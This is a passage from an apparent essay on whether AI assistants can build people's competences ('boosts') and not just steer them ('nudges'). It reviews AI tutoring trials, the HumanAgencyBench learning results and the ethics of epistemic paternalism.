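Students who had received hints did about as well on the exam as the control group, which had used textbooks, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly points out that this result shows only that the safeguards prevented harm, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that a well-designed tutor teaches. The hints were not a boost by the reversibility test, because the students' practice grades had more than doubled but they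 had no advantage when working by themselves.

Making help harder to get doesn't always protect learning. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, compared 334 university students who had only a textbook, an AI tutor they could use after reading alone, or unrestricted access to the tutor. Access to a tutor improved exam results by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to wait. This is compatible with the school experiment, because the study restricted when students could get help, not whether the tutor would give them the answer. But it is a reason to test each kind of friction separately.

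How people use an assistant also seems to matter. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without ordinary AI tools. Students with AI did better on an unaided test immediately afterwards. Part of the gain remained a week later, persisting for students who had used the AI as a tutor and fading for those who had let it write for them. However, the students chose how to use the AI, so those who used it as a tutor may have been keener to learn.

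In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning advice to econometrics students at a Chilean university. Encouraging students to use a course assistant before their midterm exam did not improve their results. Guidance on how to use it for learning led more of them to treat it as a tutor, and they did better in the final exam. The guidance resembles a boost more than the assistant does, because it taught students a way of working that they could apply or ignore.

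### AI tutors in ordinary courses

In 2026, researchers published several randomised trials of AI tutors in ordinary courses. *Teaching with Gemini*, by Google and Fab AI, covers mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, covers remedial mathematics in Tennessee, and *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers courses at the University of Maryland. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* covers tools that university teachers designed for their own classes.

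| Trial | Students | Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI | 1,763 in secondary schools | Mathematics test | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Low-scoring students in 18 middle schools | Mathematics test | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 undergraduates | Final course grade | −0.37 between sections of the same course, −0.29 overall |
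| *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* | University students | Mostly supervised pen-and-paper exams | +0.32 |

In Sierra Leone, 76 per cent of Gemini's messages asked students guiding questions, and only 2 per cent gave solutions. Khanmigo, the Khan Academy tutor used in Tennessee, also asks guiding questions and withholds answers. Yet the gains in Tennessee were much smaller, about what one would expect from practising on Khan Academy without AI.

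The most likely explanation is that the Tennessee students hardly used the tutor. Almost all tried it, but the typical student sent it a message in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5 per cent of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Chalkbeat quotes Oreopoulos as saying that a keen student could use the technology as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way". In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default, which nudges students toward a learning tool but still lets them ignore it.

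In Sierra Leone, by contrast, teachers planned each lesson around Gemini. They introduced the topic, had students use Gemini in pairs, and then led a class discussion. The comparison classes had their usual lessons, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from Gemini's questions rather than the other changes to the lessons. Google also helped run the trial, though an outside organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

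Students who were better at mathematics at the start gained more. The effect was 0.195 larger for each standard deviation in starting level. On this pattern, a student one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and a student one standard deviation below average would gain about 0.06. An assistant can therefore raise average competence while doing little for the people who most need it.

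The Maryland trial shows how a tutor can do harm even if its answers are good. Students mostly asked it for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 per cent of requests were for feedback on their own work. Their participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Students who used the tutor were also more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they had asked their instructors fewer questions. The tutor seems to have replaced activities that would have taught them more.

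That trial is weaker evidence about competence than the others. The online activities included quizzes and assignments, so lower grades may partly reflect missed work. The estimate across all courses was also not statistically significant by the usual standard. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that Liu released the trial alongside a more hopeful study of AI mathematics practice in middle schools, to show that AI in education is neither all good nor all bad. But that study only compared students who practised more with those who practised less, and the first group may have been more motivated.

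The trial across 19 universities comes closest to the reversibility test, because most of its exams were supervised and on paper. The estimated effect is positive but imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59 standard deviations. *StudentBench* (2026) also reports equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. It counts any difference smaller than 0.25 standard deviations as equivalent, so either kind of tutoring could still have a modest advantage.

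### From coursework to judging information

These trials show that people can sometimes do more without an assistant after learning with one, but none of the trials measured whether an assistant can teach people to judge what they read.

Judging information differs from coursework in several ways. Students taking a mathematics exam know there is a problem to solve, while someone who sees a post about a pill has to notice that it needs checking. Students can often find a mistake by rechecking their work, but rereading minimumwage.com would not have revealed who was behind it. Tests of how well people judge information also have to allow for general scepticism, which leads readers to reject true posts along with false ones, and coursework tests rarely have to do this.

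Some coursework tests measure knowledge rather than skill. The pill user might remember the risk of a clot for months and still not know how to assess the next post. Contractor and Reyes's one-week test is good evidence that people retain what they learn about a topic, but it can't show whether they would study the next topic any better.

The closest evidence on judgment is therefore mixed. Trained students got better at lateral reading, mostly with human teachers and without an AI assistant. People who discussed news with a persuasive chatbot did not get better at spotting fakes. An assistant that taught lateral reading might do as well as a teacher, but it would face the problem Oreopoulos and Low found in Tennessee, where most students didn't ask for help even with a fixed time for practice and a teacher in the room, neither of which a user at home has.

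### Learning modes and a benchmark for them

Developers have built assistants and settings specifically for learning. One is Google's Guided Learning, the Gemini feature that students used in Sierra Leone. *Google and Fab AI Demonstrate AI’s Impact on Math Education* quotes Google's description of the feature as using "probing and open-ended questions" and breaking problems down step by step. Khanmigo works on similar principles. The Maryland tutor lets instructors choose between direct instruction and a tutoring mode. OpenAI and Anthropic have also launched assistants for education.

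*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how well ordinary assistants help users learn when asked to. The benchmark covers six behaviours that might support people's control over their own lives, including encouraging learning. In each of its 500 tests on learning, a simulated user asks about a topic, usually for a course, and wants guidance without being told the answer. A second AI model grades the reply, starting from 10 points and deducting, for example, 7 for giving the final answer, 5 for giving a method that requires no thought from the user, and 4 for asking no guiding questions.

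In one test, a statistics student asked why a measure of how well a model fits the data kept falling as they added variables. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested adding random variables to a small dataset to see what happened, and scored 10, while Claude 3 Haiku explained the reason directly and scored 0.

The 25 models averaged only 33.5 per cent. The highest score was 62.0 per cent, for Claude 4.1 Opus, while OpenAI's best model, GPT-5, scored 42.9. The models typically worked through the problem and then stated the answer, although the user had asked them not to. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current assistants may do better.

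A perfect score on the benchmark would not show that users learned anything. Khanmigo meets the main requirements, since it withholds answers and asks questions, but students in Tennessee gained little from it. Each test consists of a single message, so the results can't show whether an assistant gives less help as a user improves. The simulated users all ask for guidance, so the benchmark doesn't test what an assistant would do for someone who only asks whether a post about a pill is true.

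The grading is somewhat uncertain too. Sturgeon and colleagues compared two of the AI graders and found that the graders agreed less about encouraging learning than about any of the other five behaviours. The team advises developers not to treat the scores as a target and suggests randomised trials to find out how the behaviours affect real students.

### Four points for checking one's own thinking

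Most of these assistants are supposed to teach a subject, but people could also be taught how to use assistants well. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) proposes boosts for metacognition, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues start from the idea that people and assistants adapt to each other. A user's existing beliefs influence what they ask, and the assistant tends to agree and to fit its answers to what the user seems to want. Over many conversations, the user may consider fewer alternatives and grow more confident without learning anything new. The researchers call such gradual changes drift. Drift isn't always bad, since people can also learn this way, but it can go unnoticed. It can happen even if every answer is accurate, because people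 take fluency and coherence as signs of reliability.

The proposal identifies four points where users can intervene and gives a cue and an action for each. The last column applies them to the user who has read about the pill.

| Point | Cue | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | The question has real consequences | Decide what role the assistant has, and plan to consult an independent source | Use the assistant to find figures, and ask a pharmacist as well |
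| During the conversation | An answer feels unusually smooth or convincing | Ask for the strongest counterargument, or for the same content in another style | Ask for the best case against taking the pill |
| Over days or weeks | The same question keeps coming up in new words | Pause, or ask how the current framing might mislead | Stop asking whether the pill is safe, and ask what else affects the risk |
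| Before acting | Checking seems unnecessary | Make an independent check that suits the stakes, and delay important decisions | Look up the regulator's figures before stopping the pill |

Users can turn some of these responses into self-nudges, for example by giving their assistant a standing instruction to argue the other side. As with the one sec app, the competence lies in knowing when and how to set this up, not in the instruction itself.

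The test needs adjusting for the other responses, because people can't show that they use an assistant well without having one. Researchers should instead take away the training and any reminders but leave the assistant. They could teach people the four responses and, a month later, give them an assistant that is sometimes wrong. The training would have worked if these people followed fewer wrong answers than an untrained group and still followed as many right ones.

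Lopez-Lopez and colleagues present a framework and a list of proposed studies, but no results. They want researchers to follow people over repeated conversations and check whether the effects wear off. Existing experiments give some indication of what such studies might find on each point.

The econometrics trial offers some support for the first point, deciding how to use an assistant before starting. Gallegos found that guidance changed how students used their assistants and how well they did in the exam. But the guidance was about learning a subject, and the students were preparing for an exam.

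The evidence on counterarguments is mixed. In the exploratory analysis from *Confirmation bias*, arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model's guess was wrong. In Rani and colleagues' experiment, people judged fake items much less accurately when the chatbot played devil's advocate (correlation of −0.56), although it did so in only six cases. The chatbot was usually right about the news items, so an argument for the other side would usually have supported the wrong answer.

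Whether to ask for a counterargument therefore depends partly on how reliable the assistant is. Suppose the assistant answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, and counterarguments lead a user to reject 3 of the 5 wrong answers but also 4 of the 95 right ones. The user ends up with 6 mistakes instead of 5. If the assistant were right about only 80 questions and the user rejected answers at the same rates, the user would avoid 12 mistakes and make about 3 new ones. Asking only when an answer feels unusually convincing probably wouldn't help, because there is little reason to expect wrong answers to feel more convincing than right ones.

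Evidence is thinnest on whether people can notice their own drift. The share of participants' messages that expressed agreement with Rani and colleagues' chatbot rose from 21 to 29 per cent over the month. This is consistent with drift, but also with the simpler explanation that people learned the chatbot was usually right. In either case, the finding doesn't show that people can notice when they are drifting.

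The last point has the best support, since the lateral-reading trials show that people can learn to check sources. The trials leave open whether people would do so when an assistant has just given them a clear answer.

Several of the cues also depend on people noticing a feeling, such as unusual confidence, just when it makes checking seem pointless. Ahlstrom-Vij raised this difficulty about optional help, and a boost for metacognition can't avoid it entirely. Cues that people can recognise without examining their own confidence may work better. For example, the pill user will know when they are about to stop taking the pill, even though they might not notice that an answer has made them too sure.

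## Whether the difference between nudges and boosts matters morally

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff argue that boosts avoid the main moral objections to nudges, because they work only if people knowingly cooperate. Herzog and Hertwig add an argument from the economist Amartya Sen, who held that autonomous people must be able to subject their choices to "reasoned scrutiny". Herzog and Hertwig think boosts require such scrutiny and nudges generally don't. If they are right, developers could defend a feature of an assistant just by showing that it is a boost.

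Sims and Müller (2019), in *Nudge versus boost: A distinction without a normative difference*, argue that every way of distinguishing nudges from boosts is either circular or fails to establish a moral difference between them.

### Sims and Müller's argument

The argument runs as follows.

1. To defend an intervention by calling it a boost, people need a way of recognising boosts, and whatever they recognise that way must have the virtues claimed for boosts.
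2. If transparency and cooperation are part of the definition of a boost, the defence is circular.
3. If a boost is anything that resembles the standard examples, some boosts lack these virtues.
4. If a boost is anything that works by a certain mechanism, none of the mechanisms proposed so far makes the required difference.
5. So calling an intervention a boost does not show that it is permissible.

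If only transparent interventions count as boosts, developers have to establish that a feature is transparent before they can call it a boost. Calling it a boost to show that it is transparent would therefore be circular, like calling a killing murder to show that it was wrong. A court has to decide whether the killing was wrongful before it can call it murder.

Including cooperation in the definition also excludes a favourite example of a boost, presenting risks as frequencies. *Is boost the new nudge?*, Mapping Ignorance's summary of the paper, explains that people can benefit from this format without being motivated to cooperate. A woman reading a screening leaflet may understand her test result better because the leaflet uses counts, without ever knowing that somebody chose them for this reason.

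Starting from examples of boosts avoids the circularity, but some of those boosts lack the virtues. Sims and Müller's main case is sex education that teaches only abstinence. It aims to help young people avoid infections and unwanted pregnancies, a goal most of them share, and they are free to engage with the lessons or ignore them. If the teachers do not properly explain other ways of preventing pregnancy, the programme builds one competence while filtering out information about the alternatives. It is then not transparent, even though by Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's reasoning the students' cooperation should make it so.

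A defender could reply that such a programme was never a boost. Boosts are supposed to help people make informed choices that fit their own goals, and students who know nothing about contraception are badly equipped to do that. This reply is stronger than Sims and Müller's charge of circularity suggests, because researchers can test whether students are better equipped without first deciding whether the programme is transparent. But the defender then has to examine what the lessons contain and what students can do after them, and once that is known, it makes little difference whether anyone calls the programme a boost.

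The leaflet is a problem for this approach too. Choosing counts because of how readers will respond looks much like telling householders that they will lose €350 a year without energy-saving measures, rather than that they will save €350 with them. Both versions are accurate, and the one about losses persuades more people. The two cases still differ because counts help people work out the right answer, while the wording about losses doesn't help them calculate anything. But that is a difference in how well people understand the information, and someone would have to measure it for each leaflet.

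### Telling boosts from nudges by how they work

Sims and Müller consider three mechanisms that might distinguish boosts from nudges. One is based on differing views of the mind, since supporters of nudging tend to see biases as fixed and supporters of boosting think people can overcome them. Sims and Müller object that these are rival theories about the same mind, so the two sides would classify the same intervention differently. Someone who believes that thinking is malleable should regard the heuristics behind nudges as malleable too, and will see a nudge as a short-term boost, while someone who believes that biases are fixed will see a boost as an educative nudge.

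This objection overlooks the possibility that some mental processes are fixed and others trainable. For example, visual illusions persist even when people know about them, but people can learn to convert percentages into counts. So it might be possible to classify interventions by the process they work on. That classification still wouldn't establish a moral difference, since relying on a fixed process can be harmless. A large red warning on a bottle of bleach relies on automatic attention, and nobody has reason to complain about it.

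The second proposal is that nudges change behaviour while boosts change competences. Sims and Müller see no clear way to separate the two, presumably because people show a competence only through their behaviour. They again seem too pessimistic, since researchers can test for a competence by giving people new problems.

But an intervention can build a competence without having any of the moral virtues claimed for boosts. In Bullock's example of physics lectures played to a sleeping person, the sleeper gains a competence without cooperating or having any chance to refuse. An AI assistant could similarly give a user less and less help with their writing, without telling them, so that they learn to manage alone. This might work as a long-term boost, but the user could still object to it.

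The third proposal is the reversibility test, which treats a persistent effect as a sign of a boost. But Sims and Müller cite research in which the effects of nudges lasted. The test also has the same moral gap as the one about competences, because an effect can last without the person ever having agreed to it.

The argument therefore succeeds, though in a slightly weaker form than Sims and Müller give it. There may be a workable way to tell many boosts from nudges by their mechanism, but transparency and consent don't follow from the mechanism. Sims and Müller do not deny the distinction, but they want people to evaluate interventions case by case, either by defending a particular theory of autonomy or by assessing the heuristics an intervention relies on. They also suggest that an intervention's social context may matter more than its type.

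### What the distinction is still good for

The distinction between nudges and boosts can be useful even if it is blurred in places. Automatic enrolment in a pension, a nudge, is clearly different from a two-hour course in statistics, a boost. Van Roekel, Reinhard and Grimmelikhuijsen hold in *Building the Behavior Change Toolkit* that the theoretical difference helps people who design interventions, although nudges and boosts can look similar in practice.

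The labels "nudge" and "boost" could help designers in a limited way. Suppose 90 of 100 training courses state their purpose, but only 30 of 100 defaults do. A designer who hasn't decided what to build would then have a reason to start with a course. Someone reviewing a finished feature can check whether it states its purpose, and after that the label gives them no further information about its transparency.

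Another reply is that the features boosts usually have, such as the opportunity to refuse, are what matter morally. Grüne-Yanoff (2021), in *Boosts*, develops this idea in response to the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, who argue that policymakers almost never know enough to correct other people's mistakes. He describes Laura, who must choose between two drugs whose makers both advertise a reduction in relative risk. She has been trained to convert such figures into counts. For the training to influence her decision, she had to choose to attend, to accept the skill, and to apply it to these drugs.

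Grüne-Yanoff stresses that the boost is the training in translating between formats. Favouring one format doesn't count, because frequencies on their own might also harm understanding. This deals with the objection about the leaflet, but only by no longer counting the leaflet as a boost. In later work, Herzog and Hertwig still include such presentations as short-term boosts, so supporters of boosting disagree about what the moral claim covers.

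The three choices explain an advantage of boosts, which is that they have no effect on people who do nothing. People can usually refuse a default too, by opting out, but it affects them if they do nothing.

A designer also needs to know less to justify a boost than a nudge. Grüne-Yanoff imagines Larry, who doesn't want to save more for retirement. Larry might be making a mistake, or he might be expecting a large inheritance or know that he will die young. A policymaker needs good evidence that people like Larry are making a mistake to justify steering him into a savings plan. Offering him training requires only that some people sometimes make that mistake, because Larry can decide whether the training applies to him. Grüne-Yanoff still calls boosts paternalistic, since they rest on somebody's diagnosis that people make mistakes, and he adds that some people may find them meddlesome and annoying.

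In practice, though, boosts don't always offer all three choices. The high school students who learned lateral reading in their government classes presumably couldn't opt out of the lessons. A skill can also become automatic. Someone who has learned to distrust the word "doubles" may do so before deciding whether to, just as a literate person can't look at a street sign without reading it. Whether people can refuse a boost depends on how it is delivered and whether the skill becomes automatic, so this too needs checking case by case.

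Nudges can also have some of the virtues claimed for boosts. A "nudge plus" adds a prompt for reflection to an ordinary nudge. In an experiment that Herzog and Hertwig describe, people using an imaginary food delivery service were first invited to pledge to eat more sustainably, and then found the most environmentally friendly meal already selected. This strengthened their intentions to choose sustainable food more than the other interventions tested, including defaults and labels alone. The pledge made the default easier to understand and question, though it was still a default. In *It's time we put agency into behavioural public policy*, Banerjee, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues (2024) present boosts as a complement to nudges and treat people's ability to own their decisions as the aim, a standard that can apply to either kind of intervention.

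### People as they are or as they might be

A published exchange in 2025 also raised the question of who has to make the effort. It began when Hertwig and colleagues called for a move from nudging to boosting in an article. They object to the low opinion of people that nudging is based on, and warn that underestimating people can be dangerous. In March 2020, British officials delayed a lockdown partly because they expected the public to tire of it. People followed the rules despite the hardship, and the delay may have caused tens of thousands of unnecessary deaths. But a lockdown is not a nudge, so this is better evidence against pessimism about the public than against nudging.

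In *The ethics of boost*, Bovens (2025) says that nudges take people as they are, while boosts take people as they might be. He compares this contrast to a change in the wording of the Lord's Prayer. In the older version, people ask God not to lead them into temptation, much as supporters of nudging ask governments not to surround people with bad choices. In the newer version, they ask God not to let them fall into temptation, much as supporters of boosting want governments to make people strong enough to choose well. Bovens doubts that boosting is always better, although the comparison makes it sound that way.

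Bovens's main example is an infographic about breast cancer screening, of the kind that supporters of boosting recommend. It shows that, out of 200 women, 4 die of breast cancer without screening and 3 die of it with screening. Screening also leads 3 women to be treated for a cancer that would never have troubled them. Britain's National Health Service declined to publish the infographic, and Bovens suspects it feared that women would stay away from screening. The health service's own leaflet gives these two results in words, along with the national totals of about 1,300 lives saved and 4,000 women treated needlessly each year. If a clearer presentation led 10 per cent of women to decline screening, and they were typical of those screened, about 130 more women would die each year and about 400 would avoid needless treatment. Bovens suggests that health authorities may sometimes want to "boost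 a bit less to save a few more lives".

In *A reply to Luc Bovens*, Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025) object that the infographic leaves out false alarms, which women also need to know about. A fuller account of the harms could put off even more women, which would sharpen the conflict. Their stronger objection is that women differ in how they weigh a small chance of being saved against a larger chance of needless treatment, and that it would be unwise to leave that judgment to a medical industry with its own interests or to officials who ignore these differences.

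Bovens's suggestion is also hard to accept for epistemic boosts because it sacrifices understanding for the sake of health, which makes it ordinary paternalism. Developers can't help users hold truer beliefs by choosing the presentation that fewer of them will understand.

Bovens also questions whether nudges and boosts are separate things. A parent who learns to make family meals last longer, so that the children eat more fruit and vegetables, has gained a skill. The longer meal is the result of a boost to the parent, but it nudges the children, who eat better because their environment has changed and not because they have learned anything. Bovens also argues that if I can increase my own capacities by nudging myself, I can authorise my spouse to nudge me, and citizens can authorise an elected government to nudge them, provided the nudges are transparent and easy to resist.

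This analogy gets weaker as it moves from self-nudging to governments to AI developers. People who nudge themselves have agreed to it, but citizens may have voted against the government that nudges them. AI developers aren't elected at all, so they would need the user's own permission. With that permission, a nudge from an assistant is morally close to a self-nudge, whatever it is called.

Bovens warns that politicians and business leaders like to make individuals responsible for problems that need wider changes. An app that helps anxious parents do maths with their children may be valuable, but it does nothing about unequal school funding. Hertwig and colleagues answer that they support laws and taxes alongside boosts, and that people have to fight together for new laws. Their answer doesn't cover how much effort a boost demands of people or whether it is fair to demand it.

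Herzog and Hertwig take this problem more seriously in their review. Credit card companies, for example, have campaigned for financial education in schools, which critics see as a way of avoiding regulation. Boosts may also widen inequality, because they require ability and motivation that some people lack. Nudges have a related problem, since people with less education or motivation may be less likely to opt out of them.

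An assistant could shift work onto its users in the same way. Suppose it often reports relative risks without the absolute ones, and its developers respond with a ten-minute lesson on asking for the missing figures. If 1 million users take the lesson, they spend about 167,000 hours learning to make up for a fault that the developers could have fixed. The lesson would still help users when they read other sources, but it would be a poor excuse for not fixing the assistant.

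The exchange ended with a disagreement about labels. Bovens thinks academics invent them largely for marketing and that they help little with moral analysis. Hertwig and colleagues reply that labels give policymakers a convenient way to remember a set of ideas and the values behind them. Both can be right, because a label can help people remember which questions to ask even if it doesn't help them find the answers.

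### An unrequested chart and an optional lesson

A feature that adds risk charts to an assistant's answers can serve as a test of whether the difference between nudges and boosts matters morally. Suppose a user asks what time of day to take a new contraceptive pill. The assistant tells her, then adds a chart she did not ask for. The chart shows 7,000 dots for each pill, with red dots for women who get a blood clot. The older pill has one red dot and the new pill has two. Herzog and Hertwig class charts like this as short-term boosts, but it would also count as an educative nudge.

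The chart requires almost no cooperation from the user, because she sees it before she can decide whether she wants to, even if she would rather not think about blood clots. She can see the figures but not the reason for adding the chart. It does at least give her evidence she can weigh for herself.

How strongly she responds to that evidence depends on the chart's design. A bar chart of the same two risks could show one bar twice as tall as the other and be just as accurate. If users who see the dots find the new pill safe and users who see the bars find it dangerous, much of what persuades them is the design. Developers could also steer users by choosing when to include a chart. If the assistant added one for 90 of every 100 medicines with small risks but only 10 of every 100 with large ones, regular users would see mostly reassuring charts and might come to think medicines safer than they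 are, even if every chart were accurate.

In the other case, the assistant answers the question and then offers a two-minute lesson on comparing risks, with one button to start it and another to skip it. This is much closer to what supporters of boosting have in mind. The user knows what the assistant is offering, and the lesson starts only if she accepts.

Small changes could undermine these advantages. Suppose 30 of every 100 users take the lesson when the two buttons look alike, and 70 do when the start button is large and bright and the skip button is small and grey. Then 40 of the 70 cooperated because of a nudge. An assistant that gave the lesson before the answer, or offered it again after every refusal, would put more pressure on users to accept. A lesson that taught users only that doubled risks are usually small would also resemble abstinence-only education, because it would leave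 out what they need to know when a doubled risk is large.

### What to judge instead of the label

The two cases differ morally in ways that can be examined directly. The important ones are whether the assistant discloses what it is doing and why, whether users can refuse, whether it influences them through reasons, and what they can do afterwards.

| Feature | Unrequested chart | Optional lesson |
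|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Figures are visible, but the purpose is hidden unless the assistant explains it | Purpose is clear if the assistant says what the lesson covers and leaves out |
| Refusal | User can ignore the chart, but only after seeing it | User can skip the lesson, if skipping is as easy as starting |
| Reasons | Good if users respond to the figures more than to the design | Good if the lesson explains why the method works and when it fails |
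| Ability afterwards | User can judge this pill | User can judge other medicines too, if the lesson works |

Developers can test most of these features. They could ask users what they think the chart is for, count how many skip the lesson under different designs, and see whether users' beliefs change when the figures change but the design stays the same. To test the last feature, they could give users a new medicine to assess without the assistant.

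The four shouldn't be added up into a single score. Bullock's sleeper gains a great deal of ability, but that doesn't make up for having no chance to refuse. A plain answer may leave users no more skilled than before, but it doesn't wrong them, because they got what they asked for. Disclosure and the chance to refuse matter most when an assistant does something the user didn't request, while a gain in ability is usually a benefit that developers may offer but don't owe.

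The chart would be much easier to defend if the assistant explained in a sentence why it was there and let users turn such charts off, even though neither change would make it less of a nudge or more of a boost.

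## Who decides which competences a boost should build

A user who can skip an assistant's lesson still has no say in what it teaches. If the developers offer a lesson on comparing risks, they have decided that this skill deserves the user's time more than others they could have taught. Boosts may therefore keep some of the paternalism that their supporters hoped to replace:

1. People have the time and attention to learn only some of the competences that could improve their thinking.
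2. Choosing between these competences requires a view of how people ought to think.
3. The developer makes the choice, and the user does not.
4. So a boost moves the paternalist's judgment from what users should believe to what they should be able to do.

Grüne-Yanoff defends boosts but partly accepts the residual paternalism argument. A policymaker who pays for a boost has judged that people will be better off with it, "thus deciding about people's benefit on their behalf".

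### What people have time to learn

Herzog and Hertwig list nine problems, including misread medical tests, online misinformation and unhealthy diets, and match each with a competence and a boost. Learning even one of these competences can take hours. The American school course in lateral reading took about six, and at that rate all nine would take 54. Few people who ask an assistant about a pill would spend even one hour learning a competence. Pang (2024), in *Epistemic Paternalism and Political Normative Epistemology*, draws on the philosopher Miranda Fricker to make a similar point about information. People have limited energy, time and attention, so good epistemic practice is highly selective.

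An assistant can ration lessons less strictly than a school does, because it could have hundreds available and offer the one that suits the user's question. But somebody still has to decide which lesson to offer when the user asks about a post that is frightening, quotes a relative risk and comes from an unfamiliar website.

### What each competence presumes

Some competences rest on very few assumptions that users would dispute. Anyone who accepts arithmetic can accept a lesson on restating a risk that "doubles" as a rise from 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000, although a user who learned nothing else might come to think that only the size of a risk matters.

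Lateral reading depends on more assumptions, because learning what others say about a source helps only if some of them deserve trust. The fact checker who investigated minimumwage.com relied on a New York Times reporter. Someone who distrusted that newspaper could follow the same steps and end up trusting the website more.

Anyone who writes a playbook of manipulation techniques has to decide what counts as manipulation. The list that Guo and colleagues used includes appeals to authority and fear. A public health official and a campaigner against vaccines would probably draw up different lists, and each might include arguments the other relies on.

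Philosophers disagree about which competences make someone a good thinker. Fratantonio asks whether critical thinking is the ability to believe what one's evidence supports or to gather enough evidence, and leaves the question open. Jenny, the girl who believes every book she reads, may be too open-minded, but people can also be too critical of evidence. Even dogmatism can be useful, since someone who already knows the truth can protect that knowledge by ignoring misleading evidence. A boost that teaches doubt could therefore help Jenny but harm a user who is already too suspicious.

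Choosing a competence requires a view of how people ought to think, but some of these views are much more controversial than others. Teaching people that 2 in 7,000 is less than 1 in 100, for example, doesn't favour one reasonable way of thinking over another. Bernal and Axtell summarise Jackson's argument that epistemic paternalism is unjustified when the same evidence permits more than one rational attitude. The same could be said of methods for weighing evidence. If there are several reasonable ways to weigh a doctor's word against a published study, training everyone in one of them takes sides.

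### Deference and independent checking

Developers would take sides most clearly if they had to choose between teaching users to defer to experts and teaching them to check things for themselves. The choice depends partly on what it means to be autonomous in one's beliefs. Pang reports that the philosopher David Godden distinguishes two views. On one, autonomous people rely on their own abilities and defer to nobody, which favours independent checking. On the other, they govern themselves by choosing whom to trust and when to stop trusting them, so they can defer to a doctor without losing autonomy.

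Suppose again that the post about the pill comes from the Hormone Safety Institute, which a rival manufacturer funds. This time the post opens with a frightening story, but its claim is still true. The table shows how the same user might judge the post after different kinds of training.

| Training | What she does | What she concludes | How it could mislead her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral reading | Finds out who funds the institute | The source is biased | She may reject a true claim |
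| Manipulation playbook | Notices the appeal to fear | The post is trying to persuade her | A doctor's honest warning could look the same |
| Absolute risks | Asks how many women in 7,000 get a clot | The increase is 1 in 7,000 | Her own risk may be much higher |
| Deference to experts | Asks her doctor | Whatever the doctor thinks | The doctor may be wrong |
| Independent checking | Reads the study behind the figures | Whatever she makes of the study | She may misread it |

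If the doctor wrongly tells her that the new pill is no riskier than the old one and she defers, she keeps a false belief that checking could have corrected. But if the study is small and 19 better studies contradict it, the doctor may know this even if she doesn't.

Training users to defer to an expert produces more true beliefs than training them to check claims themselves only if the expert is more accurate than they are. If doctors answer 90 of 100 questions correctly and users who check alone answer 75, deferring leads to 10 mistakes and checking to 25. If the adviser is right only 60 times in 100, deferring leads to 40 mistakes and checking still leads to 25. Developers with a million users can't know what kind of adviser each user will consult. Even if they knew, they would have to decide how much to value understanding relative to accuracy, since a user who checks may understand the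 risk better but be wrong more often.

A compromise is to teach people when to defer. Lateral reading already does some of this, because users decide which source to trust and then accept much of what it says without checking. But teaching this requires a standard for recognising experts, such as agreement with the scientific consensus, and users who think the consensus is corrupt will reject that standard.

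### How much the user decides

People can refuse a boost that doesn't suit them, which makes it harder to defend the claim that users don't choose what they learn. Grüne-Yanoff (2018), in *Boosts vs. Nudges from a Welfarist Perspective*, concludes that someone who proposes a nudge has to show that it corrects a mistake and leaves people better off, but someone who proposes a boost does not.

This is a good way to decide who needs a particular skill, but it doesn't determine which skills are offered. A user who accepts a lesson in lateral reading might have preferred a lesson in deference if one had been offered. It is also hard to judge a skill's value before learning it, and Grüne-Yanoff admits that people may be wrong about their own needs.

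Developers may also have their own reasons for leaving lessons out. Users who learned when an assistant's answers are unreliable might use it less, and users who understood framing might be harder to nudge. Sims and Müller's example of abstinence-only sex education shows how teaching one competence can keep people from learning about the alternatives. The freedom to decline a boost doesn't solve this problem, because users can't choose a lesson that isn't offered.

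When a user asks to learn something, she sets the aim herself rather than leaving it to the developers. If she writes that she wants to stop panicking about health news, for example, the developers' judgment affects only how the assistant helps her do that.

Whether the developers' remaining influence counts as paternalism depends on the definition. Cholbi (2016) points out that the standard definition doesn't specify which of a person's capacities a paternalistic act interferes with. Binder and Lades (2014) apply the word to support that aims to improve people's ability to make autonomous decisions, and call their proposal "autonomy-enhancing paternalism". But if paternalism means interfering with someone's inquiry without consulting them, a lesson that users can easily refuse is hardly paternalistic. The residual argument shows that boosts depend on the developers' judgment about how people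 should think, but not that this judgment overrides the user's.

### When teaching becomes withholding

The case is different when a user asks whether the post is right and gets an exercise instead of an answer. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving people reasons can be paternalistic if it comes from distrust of their ability to weigh those reasons, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is theirs to decide. Teaching can therefore be paternalistic too, although it usually seems respectful because it gives people reasons. Bondy (2024) adds that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic. An unrequested lesson could be more insulting than an argument, because it implies that the user needs help with thinking in general.

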